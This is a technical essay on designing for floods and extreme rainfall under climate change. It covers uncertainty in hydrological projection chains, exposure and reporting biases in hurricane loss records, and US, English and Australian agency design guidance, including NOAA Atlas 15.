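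Each step requires a choice among defensible methods. A common form of bias correction, quantile mapping, replaces each simulated value with the observed value of the same rank. If the wettest 1 percent of simulated days start at 30 mm and the wettest 1 percent of observed days start at 40 mm, a simulated 30 mm becomes 40 mm. A future storm wetter than anything in the reference period has no observed counterpart, so the analyst has to extrapolate in the range of rainfall that affects floods most.

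To compare the steps, researchers run many combinations and divide the variance of the results among the steps. To find the climate models' share, for example, they average the results of all the chains that use each model, then take the variance of those averages. The remaining variance comes largely from interactions between steps, as when a climate model gives unusually large floods only with one method of bias correction.

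Evin, Hingray and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty sources in a large ensemble of hydrological projections*, did this for 1,735 French catchments. They combined three emissions scenarios, six global climate models, nine regional climate models and four hydrological models into 144 chains (not every combination existed). For the highest daily flow of the year at the end of the century, global and regional climate models contributed about equally and dominated the spread. Hydrological models contributed little, and the emissions scenario almost nothing. Typically, 20 to 40 percent of the variance remained unexplained, but at some sites it was more than 60 percent. For low flows, the emissions scenario was the largest source of spread across the country.

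Emissions could still affect floods, because their share is negligible only in comparison with the chains, which varied so much that differences between scenarios barely showed. Under the highest emissions, yearly peaks in the median chain grew by up to 15 to 30 percent in the north and shrank in the south. But individual chains ranged from decreases of 75 percent to increases of 75 percent, and in every region some showed increases and others decreases.

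Evin and colleagues also found that natural variability was often more than twice as large as the spread between chains. They measured this variability mostly as the scatter of single years around each chain's long-term trend. A flood distribution already describes that scatter, so an engineer who added all of the variability to the forecast error would count the scatter twice. On the invented river, the scatter is 36 percent of the average peak, not far below the 40 percent or more that Evin and colleagues found almost everywhere in France.

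Average yearly peaks leave out the last step, the extrapolation to rare floods. Meresa, Murphy and colleagues (2021) included it in *Uncertainties and their interaction in flood hazard assessment with climate change*, which examined the change in the 100-year flood by the 2080s in four Irish catchments under a single emissions scenario. They used 12 climate models, five bias corrections, 300 parameter sets for one hydrological model and three flood distributions. Climate models contributed the most uncertainty on the Blackwater (36.5 percent) and the Slaney, bias correction on the Boyne (30 percent), and the choice of distribution on the Newport (36.3 percent). Interactions accounted for 16 to 25 percent. The figures are approximate, since those given for the Boyne add up to 109 percent.

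The distribution matters so much partly because Meresa and colleagues fitted it to only thirty simulated peaks at a time. Stationary analysis has the same sampling problem, and a better climate model would not remove it.

These shares describe the spread among the methods that analysts included. The French ensemble used only one bias correction method, so bias correction has no share there, although it was the largest source of spread on the Boyne. The Irish study used only one hydrological model, which helps explain why hydrology typically contributed about 5 percent. Neither study included future dams or land use. The four Irish rivers had three different leading sources, so the results give little basis for a general ranking, but a planner can use them to decide which step to examine at a particular site.

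### The critics and local skill

Koutsoyiannis, Makropoulos and colleagues (2009), in *Climate, hydrology, energy, water*, objected to using such chains at all. The IPCC had more confidence in climate models for temperature than for rainfall, and for continents than for smaller areas, yet hydrologists fed simulated local rainfall into their models as if it were credible. Koutsoyiannis and colleagues cited their own 2008 test, which compared climate models with station records and found local projections questionable even for temperature. For Albany, they plotted modelled and observed 30-year averages as well as individual years. The averages matter because a climate model generates its own sequence of warm and cool years, and nobody expects it to match the real one year by year.

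They also argued that global temperature had peaked in 1998, been stable from 2002 to 2005 and fallen slightly since. This argument has not held up, because global temperature has since risen well above its 1998 level. Even at the time, a dozen years was too short a record to support it, particularly since they stressed long-term persistence.

Their doubts about local rainfall and floods have held up better. After bias correction, the wettest-day rainfall that Meresa and colleagues simulated for 1976–2005 was still wrong by as much as 65 percent for some combinations of model, method and catchment. In France, the chains all project warming and most project wetter winters, but they differ on whether floods will grow. Agreement would not prove skill, because modelling groups share code and assumptions. *A simple technique for estimating an allowance for uncertain sea-level rise* (Hunter, 2012)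 cites an analysis in which 24 climate models were equivalent to only about eight independent ones.

This evidence counts against relying on any single local projection, but it doesn't justify assuming that floods will stay the same. Koutsoyiannis and colleagues themselves thought that persistence alone could produce larger changes in runoff than the IPCC had reported. Both sides' arguments therefore imply a wide range of possible futures, which affects the design even if the centre of that range doesn't change.

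### Why uncertainty raises the expected risk

If a river's annual maximum flow follows a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale σ, the yearly chance of exceeding a rare, high flow x is close to exp[(μ − x)/σ]. As with wet and dry years, raising μ increases that chance by more than lowering μ by the same amount reduces it. An error in the forecast therefore raises the average chance even if it is equally likely to go either way.

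With a normal error of standard deviation s in the location, averaging exp(error/σ) over all possible errors multiplies the exceedance probability by about

exp(s²/2σ²).

For σ = 100 m³/s, the factor is 1.13 when s is 50 m³/s and 1.65 when s is 100 m³/s. In the second case, the 100-year flood becomes roughly a 62-year flood, even though the central forecast is unchanged.

An error in the forecast, unlike a wet year, may last for the culvert's whole life. With s = 100, the expected number of floods above 760 m³/s in fifty years rises from 0.50 to 0.83, but the chance of at least one rises only from 39.5 to 44 percent, because many of the extra floods happen in futures that already have one. If the location instead varied independently each year with the same s, that chance would be 56 percent.

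Hunter recommended using the expected number of floods for this reason. In his example, a site has two equally likely futures, with a 10 percent chance of flooding during some period in one and a 90 percent chance in the other. The overall chance is 50 percent, and the expected number of floods is 1.20. If the chance were known to be 50 percent, the expected number would be only 0.69. The expected number matters less to the designer of a dike whose first failure would be catastrophic.

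To keep the expected number of floods unchanged, Hunter's method raises the structure by the central forecast of the change plus

s²/2σ.

On the invented river, the extra allowance is 12.5 m³/s for s = 50 and 50 m³/s for s = 100, whatever flood the engineer is designing for. Hunter applied the method to 198 tide gauges, using a projected sea-level rise of 0.542 metres with a standard deviation of 0.168 metres. The average allowance was 0.686 metres, 26 percent more than the projected rise. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, now provides allowances of this type for years from 2040 onwards.

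The method suits sea levels better than rivers with heavy-tailed floods, because a Gumbel distribution often fits sea levels well. If the invented river had a shape parameter of 0.2, an error of 100 m³/s in the location parameter would multiply the chance of its 100-year flood by only about 1.10, because that flood would lie much further above the location. Errors in the scale or shape, which the formula leaves out, could matter more for such a river.

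### Averaging, reporting by degree and robust design

In three scenarios for the invented river, the location parameter in fifty years is unchanged, 50 m³/s higher or 150 m³/s higher. The table gives that year's chance of exceeding each of four possible culvert capacities.

| Capacity (m³/s) | No change | Rise of 50 | Rise of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| 807 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.8% |
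| 846 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| 910 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

An engineer who gives the scenarios equal weight needs 846 m³/s for an average chance of 1 percent. Weights of 50, 40 and 10 percent reduce this to 807 m³/s. Byun and Hamlet (2020), in *A risk-based analytical framework for quantifying non-stationary flood risks*, apply the same idea to a hypothetical levee in the Wabash basin in Indiana. They estimate a flood distribution for each future year from downscaled projections and hydrological simulations, draw a large pool of extremes from these, and calculate the Design Life Level from the pool.

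Choosing one emissions scenario, as agencies often do in their guidance, gives it a weight of 100 percent, so it doesn't avoid the usual objection that weights are guesses because nobody knows the probabilities of different emissions paths. Hunter found it difficult to assign meaningful weights to his two sea-level projections and calculated a separate allowance for each. One of them used a single high-emissions scenario, which he chose because the world was broadly following it at the time. On the invented river, the choice of scenario moves the design flow anywhere between 760 and 910 m³/s, while the two sets of weights give results that differ by only 39 m³/s. Even if the weights are guesses, a reviewer can see and change them.

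Pooling projections without discussing weights still assigns weights. Of the 36 climate projections in the French ensemble, 17 use the highest emissions scenario, so a simple pool would give that scenario 47 percent of the weight because of how many runs were available. The scenarios hardly differ for French floods, so this would matter less than the weights given to the climate models.

An analyst can also report results by degree of warming and leave the date open. At the invented rain gauge, with an increase of 7 percent per degree, the 100-year daily rainfall is 138 mm after one degree of warming, 148 after two and 158 after three. The emissions path affects only when each figure applies. Fixing C in the variance formula leaves only C²Var(b), the part of the uncertainty that comes from the response to warming. If emissions forecasts change, an engineer can revise the dates without refitting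 the model.

A culvert still has an opening date and a design life, so its designer eventually has to choose one or more warming paths. A single rate of change per degree of warming can also mislead. Evin and colleagues found that average flows in southern France mostly fall under the highest emissions but rise under the lowest, so a rate taken from the warmest runs could have the wrong sign for a smaller warming. Simulating each level of warming separately is safer, although other influences, such as air pollution, may still differ between two paths that reach the same temperature.

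Robust design looks for a structure that performs acceptably in every scenario, without weighting the scenarios. Meresa and colleagues describe several methods that start from the structure and test it against a range of conditions. The 846 m³/s culvert keeps the yearly chance of an exceedance below 2 percent until the location parameter has risen by about 156 m³/s. The engineer can calculate that threshold without a climate model and then check whether any credible projection exceeds it. *Neglecting uncertainties biases house-elevation decisions to manage riverine flood risks* (Zarekarizi, Srikrishnan and Keller, 2020) uses a robust approach to study how high to raise houses. It criticizes the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's recommended elevation, the height of the 100-year flood plus a safety margin, for neglecting many uncertainties.

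Robust design still requires judgment about which scenarios to test and what performance is acceptable. With a limit of 2 percent a year, the 846 m³/s culvert passes in all three scenarios, but with a limit of 1 percent, only the 910 m³/s culvert does. Adding a scenario with a rise of 250 m³/s would increase the required capacity to 1,010 m³/s, however unlikely that rise is.

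## Separating hazard from exposure and reporting

River and rain gauges record an extreme whether or not it harms anyone. A flood enters a list of disasters only if it reaches people or property and somebody reports it, so the list can grow even if floods become no more frequent or severe. Before extrapolating such a list, whether of floods or of AI incidents, an analyst has to find out whether it grew because of changes in the hazard, exposure, or reporting.

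### Three factors behind one count

Let λ be the hazard, the yearly rate of damaging events per unit of exposure. Let E be the exposure, meaning the number of people, buildings or systems in the way, and r the share of events that enter the record. If events happen independently and each has the same chance of entering the record, the number recorded in a year follows a Poisson distribution with mean

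m = λ × E × r.

Suppose a region has 100 towns, each town has a damaging flood once every five years on average, and half of these floods enter the record. The record then gains an average of 0.2 × 100 × 0.5 = 10 floods a year. A generation later, the region has 200 towns and 75 percent of floods enter the record, so the average is 0.2 × 200 × 0.75 = 30. The number of floods recorded each year has tripled, although each town floods as often as before.

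No test on the counts alone can detect this. If the hazard had tripled while exposure and reporting stayed the same, the mean would also be 30, and every possible record would have the same probability. A longer record doesn't help. With ten years at each rate, there would be about 100 floods and then 300, and a trend test would almost certainly reject "no change", but this would only show that the product of the three factors had changed. A covariate fitted to the counts has the same problem, because it will absorb any growth in exposure or reporting that coincided with it.

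Reporting also tends to depend on an event's size, which distorts estimates of severity. Willoughby, Hernandez and Pinnock (2024), in *Trends in U.S. Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Damage, 1900–2022*, found this problem in the losses from 275 damaging storms, adjusted for growth in exposure. Individual losses, fitted on a log scale, fell by about 1.06 percent a year, but totals over five-year blocks rose by 1.06 percent a year. The record averages 5.75 storms per block before 1940 and 13.47 afterwards, and they attributed the fall mainly to small storms missing from the early years. The extra small storms in the later record lowered the average loss per storm but added little to the totals.

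### Adjusting hurricane losses for exposure

In 1998, Roger Pielke and Christopher Landsea published a correction for exposure called normalization, which estimates what a past hurricane would cost if it struck today. Weinkle, Landsea and colleagues (2018), in *Normalized hurricane damage in the continental United States 1900–2017*, used the formula

D₂₀₁₈ = D_y × I × W × P,

where D_y is the damage reported in year y. The other terms are growth factors from year y to 2018: I for prices, W for real wealth per person and P for the population of the counties affected. Hurricane Frederic caused $2.3 billion of damage in 1979. Multiplying by 2.806, 1.723 and 1.423 gives $15.8 billion. A second version, which replaces population with housing units, gives $18.6 billion.

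The Great Miami Hurricane of 1926 caused $105 million of damage, which normalization raises to $236 billion, largely because the population of Miami-Dade County has grown from about 100,000 to 2.7 million. That storm accounts for 12 percent of the roughly $2 trillion in normalized losses since 1900. Weinkle and colleagues found no significant trend in these losses.

They checked the result against hurricane records. Klotzbach, Bowen and colleagues (2018), in *Continental U.S. Hurricane Landfall Frequency and Associated Damage*, had found no significant trend since 1900 in how often hurricanes struck the US mainland or how strong they were. If normalization properly removes the effects of growth, the adjusted losses should have no trend either.

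This check is sensible but too weak to rule out a moderate change. Weinkle and colleagues list only 70 landfalls by major hurricanes (the top three of five strength categories) in 118 years. If the rate had doubled from the first half of the period to the second, a simple comparison of the two halves would detect the change about 78 percent of the time. It would miss a 50 percent increase more than half the time.

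Errors in the normalization can also offset each other, as Weinkle and colleagues acknowledged. Galveston, Texas, built a seawall after the hurricane of 1900, so a repeat would probably do less damage than the formula implies. The adjustment also uses the population of Harris County, which contains Houston and grew 64-fold. Willoughby and colleagues estimated that Galveston, where the destruction was worst, grew by only 26 percent. Overstating early losses would hide a later increase, and so would sturdier buildings, by reducing recent losses.

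### Measuring destruction by area

Grinsted, Ditlevsen and Christensen (2019), in *Normalized US hurricane damage estimates using area of total destruction, 1900−2018*, converted each loss into the area that a storm would have to destroy completely to cause it:

area = loss ÷ wealth per square kilometre at the time.

Hurricane Irma's damage in 2017 equalled about 23 percent of the wealth in the nearest 10,000 square kilometres, so its area of total destruction was 2,300 square kilometres (EcoWatch, *Most Destructive Hurricanes Now 3x More Frequent Than They Were a Century*).

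If both methods use the same region and wealth figures, the normalized loss is the equivalent area destroyed multiplied by today's wealth per square kilometre. Suppose a storm in 1926 and another in 2020 each destroyed the equivalent of 1,000 square kilometres. The first hit a city that now has $200 million of property per square kilometre, and the second hit countryside that has $10 million. Their normalized losses are $200 billion and $10 billion, a fall of 95 percent between two equally destructive storms. Measuring by area removes the scatter caused by differences in local wealth, which makes a trend easier to detect.

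Grinsted and colleagues found an upward trend and attributed it to global warming. According to a passage of their paper quoted by UPI (2019), the most damaging hurricanes had become more frequent at a rate of 330 percent per century. The University of Copenhagen claims in *Climate change resulting in bigger and more destructive hurricanes in the USA* that the new method has "eradicated" the earlier doubt. That claim is too strong, because the change of unit was not the only difference from previous work.

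### Why the trends differ

Grinsted and colleagues took their losses from an online tool run by ICAT, an insurance company. Pielke (2024), in *We Found an Excel File Online*, objected that someone had replaced the tool's figures from 1980 onwards with estimates from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) that counted more kinds of loss. The newer figures include claims on federal flood insurance, which did not exist before 1968. Pielke found that, before any adjustment for growth, the tool's losses totalled 112 percent of the official losses for 1900–1979 and 141 percent for 1980–2017. He argued that this break in the data "fully explains" the upward trend that Willoughby and colleagues found in the same data. In *Do Not Use the ICAT Hurricane Loss "Dataset"*, he called for the retraction of papers that relied on it.

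The break matters, but it looks too small to explain the whole trend. The jump from 112 to 141 percent is an increase of 26 percent. In a record from 1900 to 2022, a jump of that size in 1980 would add only about 0.26 percent a year to a fitted trend, compared with the 1.06 percent that Willoughby and colleagues reported. When they repeated the analysis with Weinkle's losses, the trend fell by a little over a third, to 0.66 percent a year. The p-value was 0.23, so the remaining trend could easily be chance.

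Willoughby and colleagues had their own objection to Weinkle's data, which put Hurricane Katrina's damage at $82 billion when the National Hurricane Center's best estimate was $125 billion. The higher figure may well be more accurate, but consistency matters more than completeness when estimating a trend. A method that always misses 30 percent of the damage gives the right trend, while one that misses 30 percent until 1980 and nothing afterwards creates a false rise. Muller, Mooney and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized Hurricane Damage in the United States*, used different sources before and after 1980 and chose not to fit a trend for that reason.

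The choice of statistic seems to matter more than the break in the data. In *Reply to Pielke (2025)*, Willoughby and colleagues reported that even with Weinkle's losses, the most damaging storms had become significantly more frequent, although total losses had not risen significantly. Grinsted and colleagues likewise found that older normalized records show an increase if one counts only the largest losses. Totals are very noisy because hurricane losses have such a heavy tail that a single storm can dominate decades of losses. Willoughby and colleagues fitted a power law with an exponent of 1.43 to the 20 costliest storms, which corresponds to a generalized Pareto shape of 0.70. In a count of storms above a threshold, each storm adds at most one, however large its loss.

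By their count, 10 of the 20 costliest storms since 1900 struck in the 23 years from 2000 to 2022. If the rate had been constant since 1900, the chance of at least 10 falling in those years would be only 0.2 percent. But the Atlantic alternates between warm and cool phases lasting decades, and all 23 of those years fell in a warm phase. Eight more of the 20 storms struck during the twentieth century's 44 warm-phase years. If all warm years had the same rate, the chance of at least 10 of these 18 storms falling in the later period would be about 5 percent. That is still suggestive, but much weaker evidence of a lasting change in the hazard. The ranking also relies on losses from the disputed ICAT data.

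The exposure adjustment is also unsettled. Muller and colleagues ranked Katrina first, at $234 billion, with the 1926 Miami storm at $178 billion. A year and a half later, the same group weighted population and housing by the area within each storm's strongest winds and ranked the Miami storm above Katrina (Mooney, Muller and colleagues, 2026, *Normalized Continental US Tropical Cyclone Damage Estimates From 1900–2023*).

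### Events that nobody recorded

Adjusting for exposure cannot restore storms missing from the record. Before satellites, a hurricane that stayed at sea entered the Atlantic record only if a ship encountered it. Gabriel Vecchi and Thomas Knutson estimated how many were missed by comparing the tracks of satellite-era storms with the positions of ships in earlier years and counting the storms that the ships would have missed.

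Suppose ships in some past decade would have met 80 percent of modern storms. If they recorded 8 storms a year, the best estimate of the true number is 8/0.8, or 10. If the share could be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent, the estimate ranges from 8.9 to 11.4, so a modest error in the reporting rate can create or hide a trend. The method also assumes that storms followed much the same tracks then as they do now. *Changes in Atlantic major hurricane frequency since the late-19th century* applies this kind of correction to stronger storms and attributes the long-term rise in their recorded number largely to better observation.

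Disaster databases are harder to correct, because nobody has a record of where reporters and officials were looking. EM-DAT, an international database kept at the University of Louvain in Belgium, generally includes an event if at least ten people died, at least a hundred were affected, or a government declared an emergency or asked for international help. Its managers warn that entries from before 2000 are particularly prone to reporting bias. Whether an event qualifies also depends on exposure, since the same flood is more likely to affect a hundred people after a valley fills with houses. Comparing trends in small and large disasters is a useful check. If the number of small disasters in the record rises while the number of large ones stays level, better reporting is a likelier cause than a growing hazard.

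### Four remedies and what they cost

Suppose that a fifth of the floods in the invented region are large, and that all of these are recorded in both periods. Suppose also that 30 of the original towns have kept complete flood logs throughout and have not grown. The table shows the yearly averages an analyst would get.

| What the analyst counts | Early | Late | Apparent change in hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
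| All recorded floods | 10 | 30 | Triples |
| All recorded floods per 100 towns | 10 | 15 | Rises by half |
| Large floods | 4 | 8 | Doubles |
| Large floods per 100 towns | 4 | 4 | None |
| Floods in the 30 towns with logs | 6 | 6 | None |

Dividing by the number of towns is the simplest form of an offset. In a Poisson model with a covariate c, the analyst writes

ln(mean in year t) = ln(E_t) + a + b·c_t

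and fixes the coefficient of ln(E_t) at one, so that the model estimates events per unit of exposure. This discards no events, but it needs a measurement of exposure for every year, and any error in that measurement passes into the hazard. If exposure doubled but the analyst's figures show growth of only 80 percent, the hazard appears to rise by 11 percent. An offset also leaves changes in reporting untouched, as the second row shows.

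A high severity threshold deals with changes in reporting but discards most of the data. With ten years from each period, the analyst has about 40 large floods in the first and 80 in the second, instead of 100 and 300 floods of all sizes. The 95 percent interval for the change in hazard is about −32 to +46 percent. If the analyst knew the reporting rates exactly and could use every flood, the interval would be −20 to +25 percent. In the hurricane record of Willoughby and colleagues, raising the threshold from $17 billion to $31 billion cuts the number of storms from 40 to 20.

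The towns with logs recorded floods equally well throughout. Using only those towns removes both problems, but ten years from each period give only 60 floods and an interval of −30 to +43 percent. Hurricane landfalls on a well-populated coast are a similar subset, but they leave out storms that stayed at sea. They may also be unrepresentative, since storm tracks could shift towards or away from that coast.

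The most reliable remedy is an instrument, such as a river gauge, that records the hazard whether or not anyone reports damage. Weinkle and colleagues themselves advise against using normalized losses to look for climate trends, because climate data are better suited to that purpose. But a gauge measures the hazard at only one place and does not measure harm. Many rivers have no gauge, and many gauge records are too short to reveal a trend. To forecast losses, an analyst still has to add exposure back.

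### The billion-dollar disaster list

NOAA's best-known record of disaster losses has problems with both exposure and continuity. Pielke writes in *Scientific integrity and U.S. "Billion Dollar Disasters"* that in the late 1990s the agency began publishing a tally of US weather disasters that cost more than $1 billion. It later adjusted the losses for inflation, but the threshold does not rise as more property accumulates in the path of storms. A storm that would have cost $600 million in 1980 can qualify today because there is twice as much property to destroy.

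The count can grow faster than the losses. If losses near the threshold followed the power law that Willoughby and colleagues fitted to the costliest hurricanes, doubling every loss would multiply the number above the threshold by 2^1.43, or 2.7, with no change in the weather. Pielke considers the list unsuitable for detecting trends in extreme weather. Fix attacks his paper on the subject in *Roger Pielke Jr.'s Appallingly Bad Analysis of Billion Dollar Disasters*, but the fixed threshold does make it hard to use the count as a measure of hazard.

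The list was still valuable as a public record of costs. Insurers keep detailed figures, but their losses by event and county are not readily available, according to The Invading Sea, a Florida news site. In May 2025 NOAA announced that it would stop updating the list, so its version ends with the disasters of 2024. Climate Central, a non-profit research group, revived the list that October under the scientist who had run it at NOAA.

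A damage record can change keepers without a break in the series if someone values a set of past disasters by both the old and the new methods. Suppose the two estimates for a single disaster typically differ by 20 percent in either direction. Valuing twenty disasters both ways would then give the average ratio between the estimates to within about 9 percent. That is precise enough to detect a jump like the 26 percent one in the ICAT data, but probably not a jump of 5 percent.

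## Design standards and agency guidance, 2009 to 2026

NOAA's rainfall estimates help determine what Americans build, because many local codes require engineers to use them. Agencies had to set design standards while hydrologists still disagreed about stationarity. Between 2009 and 2026, most of the agencies described here kept a stationary estimate of the flood or storm and added an allowance for climate change.

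### The Army Corps of Engineers and Bulletin 17C

The US Army Corps of Engineers began with the sea, where the direction of change was clearest. From 2009 it required planners of coastal projects to test their designs against three paths of sea-level rise. In the 2013 version of the rule, the global rise in metres t years after 1992 is

0.0017t + bt²,

where b is zero on the low path, 0.0000271 on the intermediate path and 0.000113 on the high path. By 2100 the sea has risen by 0.18, 0.50 or 1.50 metres, before any correction for local land movement. The Corps attached no probabilities to the paths, so this is a form of robust design.

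The Corps asked for less on rivers. In guidance issued in 2014 and renewed in 2018, it told planners to review the research on their basin, test annual peak flows for trends and abrupt shifts, and describe the climate risks in words. This assessment did not change the calculated design flow. The caution is understandable where climate models disagree, but a planner could identify a serious risk and still use the same design flow.

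Bulletin 17C, the 2018 guidelines by England, Cohn and colleagues, replaced the federal manual of 1982 but kept the log-Pearson Type III distribution and the assumption of stationarity. Analysts may use parameters that vary over time where scientific evidence is good enough to quantify a change. They should document and justify their method, but the guidelines do not prescribe one. No alternative had general support, and letting each agency choose its own would have undermined consistency, the manuals' original aim.

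The 2018 method mainly improved the use of incomplete records. Suppose the invented river has fifty years of gauged peaks, and old newspapers show that no flood exceeded 900 m³/s in the fifty years before that. The method treats the peak in each ungauged year as a value between 0 and 900 m³/s. It starts with a trial mean, standard deviation and skew, calculates the average contribution of the ungauged years to these three figures under that distribution, updates the figures and repeats until they stop changing. The extra years reduce sampling error but make the estimate more dependent on stationarity. If a city has since covered half the basin, the earlier decades without large floods will pull the estimate down.

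### The federal flood standard

The Federal Flood Risk Management Standard applied to building projects that the US government pays for. President Obama created it by executive order in January 2015. It gave agencies three ways to decide how high to build:

- use the best available climate science to estimate the future flood;
- add 2 feet to the height of the 100-year flood, or 3 feet for critical buildings such as hospitals;
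- build to the 500-year flood.

Only the first option requires a forecast. The others add a margin to a stationary estimate. On the invented river, the 500-year flood is 921 m³/s. If the location parameter rose by 1 m³/s a year for fifty years, that flow would still have a return period of about 300 years. The protection from 2 extra feet varies more with terrain, because a modest increase in flow can raise the water that much in a narrow valley, while on a wide floodplain that rise may take a far larger flood.

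President Trump revoked the order in August 2017, ten days before Hurricane Harvey reached Texas. President Biden restored it in May 2021, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wrote the standard into its rules in 2024. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, and FEMA stopped applying the standard that March. Revoking an order does not by itself repeal the regulations that agencies adopted under it, so the standard can remain in an agency's rules even when the agency doesn't apply it. The federal requirement for a building meant to last fifty years could have depended on the year its funding arrived.

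### England's allowances

From 2006, English planning policy added a flat 20 percent to peak river flows for the years after 2025. The Environment Agency replaced this with regional figures in 2016 and with figures for smaller catchments in 2021. For each catchment and period, it publishes three allowances based on the range of projections: central (50th percentile), higher central (70th) and upper end (95th). Most developments use the central allowance, while essential infrastructure uses the higher central one. The engineer increases a flood estimate by the published percentage and needs no climate model.

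The Environment Agency also developed interim guidance on non-stationary flood frequency, alongside the research by Faulkner and colleagues. Non-stationary analysis can show how far today's hazard has moved from the average of the record, but combining it with the 2021 allowances requires care because they measure change from 1981–2000.

Suppose the invented river's 100-year flood was 760 m³/s in 1990 and has risen by 1 m³/s a year since. With a 20 percent allowance added to the 1990 value, the design flow should be 912 m³/s. An engineer who fits the trend and adds the full 20 percent to the 2026 value of 796 m³/s gets 955 m³/s, which counts the change since 1990 twice.

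### Australia's rates by storm duration

Australian Rainfall and Runoff, the national flood guideline, had recommended increasing design rainfall by 5 percent per degree of warming. Its revision of August 2024 raised the rate to 8 percent for storms lasting 24 hours or more and 15 percent for those lasting an hour or less, with intermediate rates in between. The engineer starts from the Bureau of Meteorology's stationary estimate and calculates

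future rainfall = present estimate × (1 + rate)^ΔT,

where ΔT is global warming since 1961–1990. Two degrees add 17 percent to a day's rain and 32 percent to an hour's.

The division by duration fits the evidence that short storms can intensify faster than the Clausius–Clapeyron rate, but the short-storm figure is uncertain. The guideline gives a likely range of 7 to 28 percent per degree, so two degrees of warming could add 14 to 64 percent to rainfall. Warming also dries the soil between storms, so the 2024 revision adjusts both how much rain falls and how much soaks into the ground, which a simple uplift on river flow cannot do.

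### NOAA Atlas 14 and its successor

US engineers look up design rainfall in NOAA Atlas 14, which the agency has published region by region since 2004. For each gauge, NOAA fitted a GEV distribution to the yearly maxima by L-moments, combining the gauge's own average with measures of spread and skewness pooled from its neighbours. The method assumes stationarity. Most places in Texas used an atlas from 1961 until the state's volume came out in 2018, according to KEDT's *Latest Precipitation Models Still Seem to Underestimate Risk*.

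In 2022 Congress's infrastructure law gave NOAA money to replace Atlas 14 with Atlas 15, which will cover the whole country. Volume 1 will estimate current rainfall using trends in past observations, and Volume 2 will use climate models to project it to 2100. Dan Walker, a geologist quoted in ASCE's *Good news for engineers* (2025), welcomed the new atlas as a move away from designs that rely entirely on historical observations. Atlas 15 will not replace Atlas 14 until NOAA publishes the final version. NOAA is still preparing another volume of Atlas 14, for seven jurisdictions from Pennsylvania to South Carolina, according to its *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026).

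### How the Montana pilot worked

NOAA tested the new methods on Montana and released the results in September 2024. Perica, Hanrahan and colleagues (2025), in *NOAA Atlas 15 Pilot Technical Report*, describe a GEV model with

location = a₁ × M × (1 + a₂G),

scale = b₁ × M × (1 + b₂G),

and a constant shape. M is the average yearly maximum at the site, and G is a 30-year moving average of global temperature relative to 1851–1900, about 1.1 °C in 2023. They also tried carbon dioxide as the covariate, which gave nearly identical results for 2023.

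The model lets location and scale change separately and does not impose the Clausius–Clapeyron rate. Suppose the invented rain gauge had a location of 60 mm and a scale of 15 mm in the late nineteenth century, with a₂ equal to 0.05 and b₂ equal to 0.10. At 1.1 °C of warming, the 2-year rainfall increases by 6 percent and the 100-year rainfall by 8 percent, from 129 to 140 mm. Either coefficient can also be negative, and the fitted rainfall decreased in parts of Montana.

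To estimate the coefficients at one gauge, the team:

1. collected the yearly maxima from all gauges within 160 km;
2. gave each gauge a weight between 0 and 1 for its distance, elevation, average rainfall, the height of any ridge in between and the similarity of its rainfall distribution;
3. multiplied these weights, so that a zero on any one of them excluded the gauge;
4. fitted the GEV by maximum likelihood to the weighted data.

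They then interpolated the results to a grid with cells less than a kilometre wide. To estimate the uncertainty, they generated 1,000 synthetic datasets that allowed for the correlation between neighbouring gauges.

Setting a₂ and b₂ to zero gives a stationary model, which Perica and colleagues compared with the non-stationary one using a version of AIC corrected for small samples. The non-stationary model did better where rainfall had changed most, but where rainfall had hardly changed, the penalty for the extra terms outweighed the improvement in fit. Estimates of the 100-year rainfall were generally within about 20 percent of Atlas 14's. The team attributed the differences largely to the non-stationary framework because their geographical pattern matched that of the fitted changes.

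Keeping the covariate at every site avoids the problems of letting a significance test choose the model at each one. But an AIC comparison does not show that the local trends will continue. Some of them may not be real, because sampling error can also produce apparent increases and decreases that neighbouring gauges share.

### Projecting rainfall by degree of warming

For Volume 2, the pilot multiplied the Volume 1 estimate by an adjustment factor. The team downscaled 16 global climate models with two statistical methods each, which gave 32 simulations. For each simulation, they estimated rainfall in 2023 and at a given level of global warming, and calculated the percentage change. They then smoothed the changes over a few hundred kilometres and averaged the 32 results. A 12 percent increase would raise a 100-year rainfall of 129 mm to 144 mm.

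The models reach 3 °C of warming at different times, between 2040 and 2078 under the highest emissions scenario. Comparing them at the same temperature removes much of that disagreement. An engineer can look up a level of warming directly, or a decade from 2030 to 2100 under an intermediate or a very high emissions scenario. Perica and colleagues assumed that rainfall at a given global temperature does not depend on how fast the world reached it, and said they had no evidence to the contrary.

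Few simulations represented storms shorter than a day, so the team used seven regional simulations to compare changes in short storms with changes in daily rain, then scaled the daily factors accordingly. The full atlas is to use more data sets, which should improve estimates for the short durations that matter most for city drains.

LOCA2, one of the two statistically downscaled data sets behind the daily factors, has since been revised to address extreme rainfall values that were 5 to 10 percent too low, as described in USGS's *Revised CMIP6-LOCA2 (v20240915) precipitation extreme metrics* (2026). Such an error would cancel out of the adjustment factors if it affected present and future rainfall equally, but would distort them if it grew with warming.

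### The 2025 pause and the status of Volume 2

In the spring of 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered a review of Volume 2. By mid-July, work on it had been on hold for months, according to current and former officials cited in the Daily Herald's *NOAA was developing tool to help communities prepare for extreme rainfall*. The suspension was indefinite, although the research was almost complete. Work on Volume 1 continued.

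The administration reversed the decision in July, soon after it became public, according to ENR's *Work to resume on NOAA’s Atlas 15*. Flash floods in Texas that month had killed more than 130 people and drawn criticism of staff shortages at the National Weather Service. In August, the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *After Brief Delay, NOAA’s Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead* (2025) reported that NOAA had confirmed it would proceed with both volumes.

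ASFPM described a contract pause of about a month, which seems to contradict the officials' account of a hold lasting months. They may be describing different interruptions, one to the contracts for the whole project and the other to the review of Volume 2. Either way, the reports of an indefinite suspension predate the restart, so they are not good evidence that Volume 2 has been abandoned.

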